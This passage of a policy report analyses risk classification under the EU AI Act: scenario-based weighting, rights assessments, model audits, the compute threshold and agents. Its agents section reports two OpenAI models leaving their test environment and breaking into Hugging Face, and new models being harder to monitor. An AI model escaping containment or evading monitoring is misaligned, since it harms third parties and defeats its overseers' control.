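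Their accepted range makes more sense in light of another source they use, the British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, the burden of a safety measure may exceed its benefit, as long as it is not grossly disproportionate. A limit of 4 would then allow a ban whose burden is up to four times the value of what it protects, while a quotient below 1 would mean that there is room for stricter rules. The test is coherent, but it favours restriction much more than Alexy's does, and the authors do not defend the number 4 beyond calling the range reasonable for their scale.

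The range also often fails to select a single category. When the two abstract weights are equal they cancel out, and only Ix and Cy matter:

| Importance of the competing value | Ban | High | Limited | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major (16) | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Severe (4) | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Moderate (2) | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Light (1) | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The reoffending example is in the "severe" row, where a ban scores 4 and the high-risk category scores 1. Since both pass, the test can't show that the software should be banned rather than placed in the lighter high-risk category. Under Alexy's rule, the ban would fail and the high-risk category would tie, leaving the legislator free to choose that category.

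A deeper problem is that Ix depends only on the category. A ban always scores 16, whether the software predicts reoffending well or hardly better than chance, yet banning a useless tool would do almost no harm to public safety. The paper criticises the Act for settling the balance of values before examining the case, but its own scoring settles one side of that balance in advance. To keep the presentation simple, the paper also leaves out the part of Alexy's formula that reflects how reliable the evidence is. That part may matter more than the rest for new AI systems, where the evidence of harm is often thin.

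An assessor could fix this fairly simply by estimating Ix from the benefits that people would actually lose in the scenario, and by applying the necessity test whenever several categories pass.

### Who would use it

The authors' three uses for the method fare differently under the final text of the Act.

The most ambitious use of the method is to build it into the implementation of the law. EU institutions, perhaps through the AI Office, would list the main drivers and outside risks for each area in Annex III and set the abstract weights of the principles. National authorities would then assess particular cases. The text of the Act would barely change, but the authors consider this the least feasible use because the Act follows the model of product safety law. It is also hard to reconcile with their admission that nobody can fix compulsory numerical values for EU rights in advance.

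A company could also use the method to contest a high-risk label, and the authors would extend this option to banned systems. The adopted Act leaves little room for either. A low risk score does not meet any of the conditions for exemption in Article 6(3), and software that profiles defendants is not eligible for that exemption. The bans have some specific exceptions but no general procedure for showing that a system is harmless.

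The method is most promising for internal risk management. The paper assigns the Article 9 risk management duty to deployers, whereas the adopted Act puts it on providers, but the list of determinants is useful to both. A public body preparing a fundamental rights assessment under Article 27 could take its questions from step 1 without using the weight formula.

### The case for fixed categories

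Novelli and colleagues concede that broad fields make systems easier to approve and monitor, and that very detailed rules may give companies too little guidance. A provider usually sells one product to many customers and needs to know its duties before the first sale. With a fixed list, it can compare the product's intended purpose with the entries, whereas a scenario-based assessment could give different answers for different customers. An authority that doubts a low rating would also have to redo the scenario analysis.

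The authors accept that scenario assessments could deter investment in the short run. They suggest three remedies: official lists of key drivers for each area, automated risk identification, and a gradual start with a few deployers of less risky systems. In the long run, they expect savings, because fewer harmless systems would face strict rules. This is plausible, but they don't estimate the costs or the savings.

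Novelli and colleagues respond to the worry that enforcement would differ between countries by arguing that an accurate assessment has to depend on context, and that the Commission and the Court of Justice would supervise the procedure. They were more candid in the working paper, where they called the model "only suboptimal" for anyone who finds such differences a problem. They also mention that some member states are backsliding on fundamental rights, which they take as a reason for strong supervision by the Court. It is also a reason not to let those states' authorities decide how much weight a defendant's rights deserve.

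### Rights before balancing

Mantelero has a different objection, about the place of rights in the calculation. He thinks a closed list of high-risk uses is poorly suited to a fast-moving technology, and contrasts it with EU data protection law, which leaves organisations to assess the risk of each operation. But he also criticises basing a law mainly on risk. In his view, data protection law keeps processing off the market if a high risk to rights remains, while the AI Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable". He would have preferred guiding principles for AI, with fundamental rights shaping a system's design from the start.

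Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also criticises assessment models that add up unlike variables or report one combined effect on all fundamental rights. He proposes assessing each right separately. A gain for one right cannot make up for damage to another, and any balancing comes only afterwards. For the reoffending software, an assessor would first establish its effects on equality and on the right to a defence, and could not reduce either finding because the software made trials more efficient.

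His scales are ordinal: they rank impacts without measuring the distance between them. This is a serious problem for the weight formula, because it multiplies and divides the scores. If "severe" means only "worse than moderate", the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 are as valid as 1, 2, 4 and 16. With the simpler scores, the reoffending example gives (4 × 3) / (3 × 3), or about 1.3, and lowering Cy to moderate gives 2. Both results are within the accepted range, so the ban still passes after a change that made it fail before, even though the judgments about the facts and the ranking of the values are the same.

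Much of the scenario method could be kept despite this objection. An assessor could apply steps 1 and 2 to each right separately, then argue in words, as courts commonly do, about whether a public interest justifies the remaining damage. The result would look less exact, but a defendant or a judge could see which right was harmed and challenge the reasoning about it.

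## Assessing general-purpose AI

A risk scenario needs a purpose and a setting, and general-purpose AI (GPAI) has neither until somebody uses it. The developer of a CV-screening tool knows that it will affect job applicants and their right to equal treatment, but the developer of a large language model knows only that customers will use it for many things, some of them not yet thought of. Without a defined field of use, the developer cannot tell which rights are at stake and has no basis for classifying the model by use.

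Novelli and colleagues object to an amendment, proposed during the negotiations, that would have classified all GPAI as high-risk. They argue that if developers can't foresee a system's purposes, developers also can't foresee which values it will affect, so any category fixed in advance is arbitrary. They add that treating all GPAI alike might hurt innovation, but give no evidence of how much. They consider risk scenarios the only way to avoid regulating all GPAI in the same way.

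The paper on the Switch, the Ladder and the Matrix is little help in assessing general-purpose AI (GPAI). Mökander and colleagues describe all current AI as narrow, meaning built for limited tasks, and do not discuss GPAI.

### The language-model example

In their short 2023 article, Novelli's group applied the four determinants of risk to a language model specialised in dialogue, like the one behind ChatGPT:

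- **Hazard:** the model's opacity, the size of its dataset, and poor or misused training data. In combination, these can lead to discriminatory output.
- **Exposure:** copyright in the training data and the privacy of the people it describes. The assessor balances these against the values the model serves, such as public safety.
- **Vulnerability:** ethnicity, gender, wealth, age and education, which can make people more susceptible to discrimination or misinformation.
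- **Response:** data standards, transparency, checks for bias, human oversight, and differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to the training data so that attackers can't extract personal information.

Among the risks outside the model, the article mentions that strict rules on data sources could weaken competition.

The example gives no severity, likelihood or risk category, and it describes no particular use of the model. It is therefore closer to a list of common problems with language models than to a scenario.

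If the setting is specified, the method could give different risk levels to different uses of the same model. Suppose a shop uses a model to write product descriptions, and a clinic uses it to answer patients' questions about medicines. Suppose also that the likelihood of a harmful mistake within a year is 0.3 in both places, but the harm would be light in the shop and serious in the clinic. The group's table of severity and likelihood rates the shop's use as a minimal risk and the clinic's as a high one, and that difference seems right. However, this classifies only the two applications, and the company that trained the model still doesn't know what it should do before releasing it.

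### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three linked audits to fill this gap. Two of its four authors, Mökander and Floridi, also worked on the Switch, Ladder and Matrix paper. The questions about the clinic's chatbot are this report's own illustrations.

| Audit | What the auditor examines | A question about the clinic's chatbot |
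|---|---|---|
| Governance | The company behind the model: its development process, quality management, incentives and division of responsibilities | Who can stop a release if the tests go badly? |
| Model | The model after its initial training and before release: its data, design, performance and limitations | How often does it invent drug interactions? |
| Application | A product built on the model: its legal compliance and its effects over time | Does it refer urgent cases to a nurse, and does it still do so after an update? |

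The results of each audit are useful in the others. If the model audit finds that a model often invents drug interactions, the clinic's auditor knows to check for them, and the provider can use failures found in the clinic to decide what to fix.

The authors argue that auditing applications alone would not be enough, because some problems, such as how a company obtained its training data, are best dealt with before anyone builds an application, and because providers are responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. They also want outside auditors, because internal ones may collude with the company and managers may ignore findings that threaten the business. Outside auditors would still need the provider's cooperation, since many models are accessible only through an interface that hides their inner workings.

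Large models can show unexpected capabilities and some keep learning, so a single check before release is not enough. The proposal therefore includes continuous monitoring of applications. It doesn't specify who should do the audits or who should make a provider act on the findings, a large omission for anyone who wants to turn it into law.

A scenario-based assessment would fit into the application audit. The other two audits cover what such an assessment misses.

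### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

The adopted AI Act also separates models from applications. If a company builds a GPAI model into a system for a use on the high-risk list, the ordinary rules apply to that system. Under Article 25, an employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with two levels of duties. All providers of GPAI models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation and inform the developers who build on their models, though providers of many open-source models are exempt from these two duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate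 cybersecurity.

A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51 presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps). A common estimate of this total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it is 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the extra duties apply.

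This threshold works as a Switch within a two-step Ladder. Unlike the German Ladder, this Ladder ranks models by their capabilities. The European Parliament's research service draws the same distinction, noting that the Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and GPAI models according to their capabilities.

The Switch can be overridden in either direction. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold on the upper step, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria for this decision, in Annex XIII, form a small Matrix and include the model's size, data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users.

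The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Signing is voluntary. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

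It also requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. These scenarios start from a type of harm, whereas those of Novelli and colleagues start from the setting in which a system is used.

Commitment 8 of the Code resembles the governance audit. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the commitment requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. In an audit, an outsider would also check whether this arrangement works.

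The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of compliance. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not yet requested a standard for GPAI models by October 2026.

### Enforcement and the compute threshold

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

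The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. Known enforcement against model providers does not appear to have gone beyond such requests so far.

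The newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, also summarises an open letter from three civil society organisations. The organisations object that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. Self-reporting also affects classification, because the provider's own count of operations determines whether its model is above the threshold.

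The threshold still appears to be 10²⁵. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on plans to update it, and that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

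By the criteria for a good classification, the compute threshold is simple but not stable. More ordinary models exceed it as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods let smaller models reach capabilities that once required that much compute. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the capable smaller ones.

### Whether the rules follow risk

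In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ebers (2024) argues that the systemic-risk rules contradict the Act's principle of matching rules to risks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe), a trade body for technology companies, supported the paper. Ebers states that the paper is independent academic research, but the association's members have an interest in its conclusion.

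One of Ebers's two main objections concerns the word "systemic". Elsewhere the Act treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. For GPAI models, systemic risk refers to broad effects on public health, safety or society as a whole, which nobody can specify or quantify in the same way. Providers therefore have little guidance on what to reduce.

The other objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Risk also depends on a model's architecture, the quality of its training and the context of use, and smaller models can be as risky as larger ones. Ebers regards the threshold as a political number that France and Germany lobbied for to protect two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Ebers would keep the Commission's power to amend the threshold and have the Commission add benchmarks based on evidence from actual use.

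The objection to using compute as a threshold is persuasive, and the power to classify smaller models individually only partly addresses it. The objection to the term "systemic" was stronger in 2024, before the Code named four risks to assess. Even so, an estimate of the likelihood of loss of control would be far more speculative than an estimate of the likelihood of errors in a clinic's chatbot.

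Neither objection shows that regulators should look only at applications. Some dangers arise before a model has any particular use: someone may steal the model, or it may have memorised personal data. Developers also use models that they never sell, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may still cover such models.

Other harms come from the combined effect of many uses. *The AI Act and the risks posed by generative AI models* (Elgesem, 2023) gives the example of false information, which can erode trust in all sources even if no single use puts a vulnerable person at serious risk. An assessor who examined each application separately could rate them all as minimal risk and miss the overall effect. Elgesem concludes that the law must require developers to make their models mostly truthful, but doubts whether developers can do so.

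Downstream users also can't do the developer's part of the assessment. The clinic can test its chatbot's answers, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Without duties on the provider, the clinic would be responsible for risks it can't see or fix.

### Agents that choose their own steps

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing the steps and tools itself. The purpose of a general-purpose agent can remain partly unspecified even after deployment.

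Suppose an employer asks an agent to fill a vacancy. The agent might advertise the job, search for candidates online and rank the applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the employer never asked for it. Article 25 applies to someone who changes a system's purpose, and it is unclear whether the employer has done so.

An assessor would also struggle to list who is exposed. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A scenario for a contained test would have listed OpenAI's own computers under exposure, but probably not another company's.

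Nobody can write a scenario for every path an agent might take. If an agent chooses among ten tools at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. An assessor could instead start from the agent's permissions, such as its accounts, files, spending limit and internet access, and treat everything they let it reach as exposed. The employer could then lower the risk by withdrawing permissions, such as access to applicants' files. The Hugging Face incident suggests that at least one scenario should assume these limits fail.

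Such an assessment would need frequent updates, because a new model or tool can change what the agent does. Continuous monitoring, as in *Auditing large language models*, suits agents better than a category assigned once. But monitoring may become less reliable. Uuk notes that the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also cover reports that new models are technically harder to monitor. If those reports are right, an assessor should treat monitoring as a weaker response measure and raise the estimated likelihood of harm.

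EU advice on agents is at an early stage. At its meeting on 16 November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents only as a possible topic for future work.
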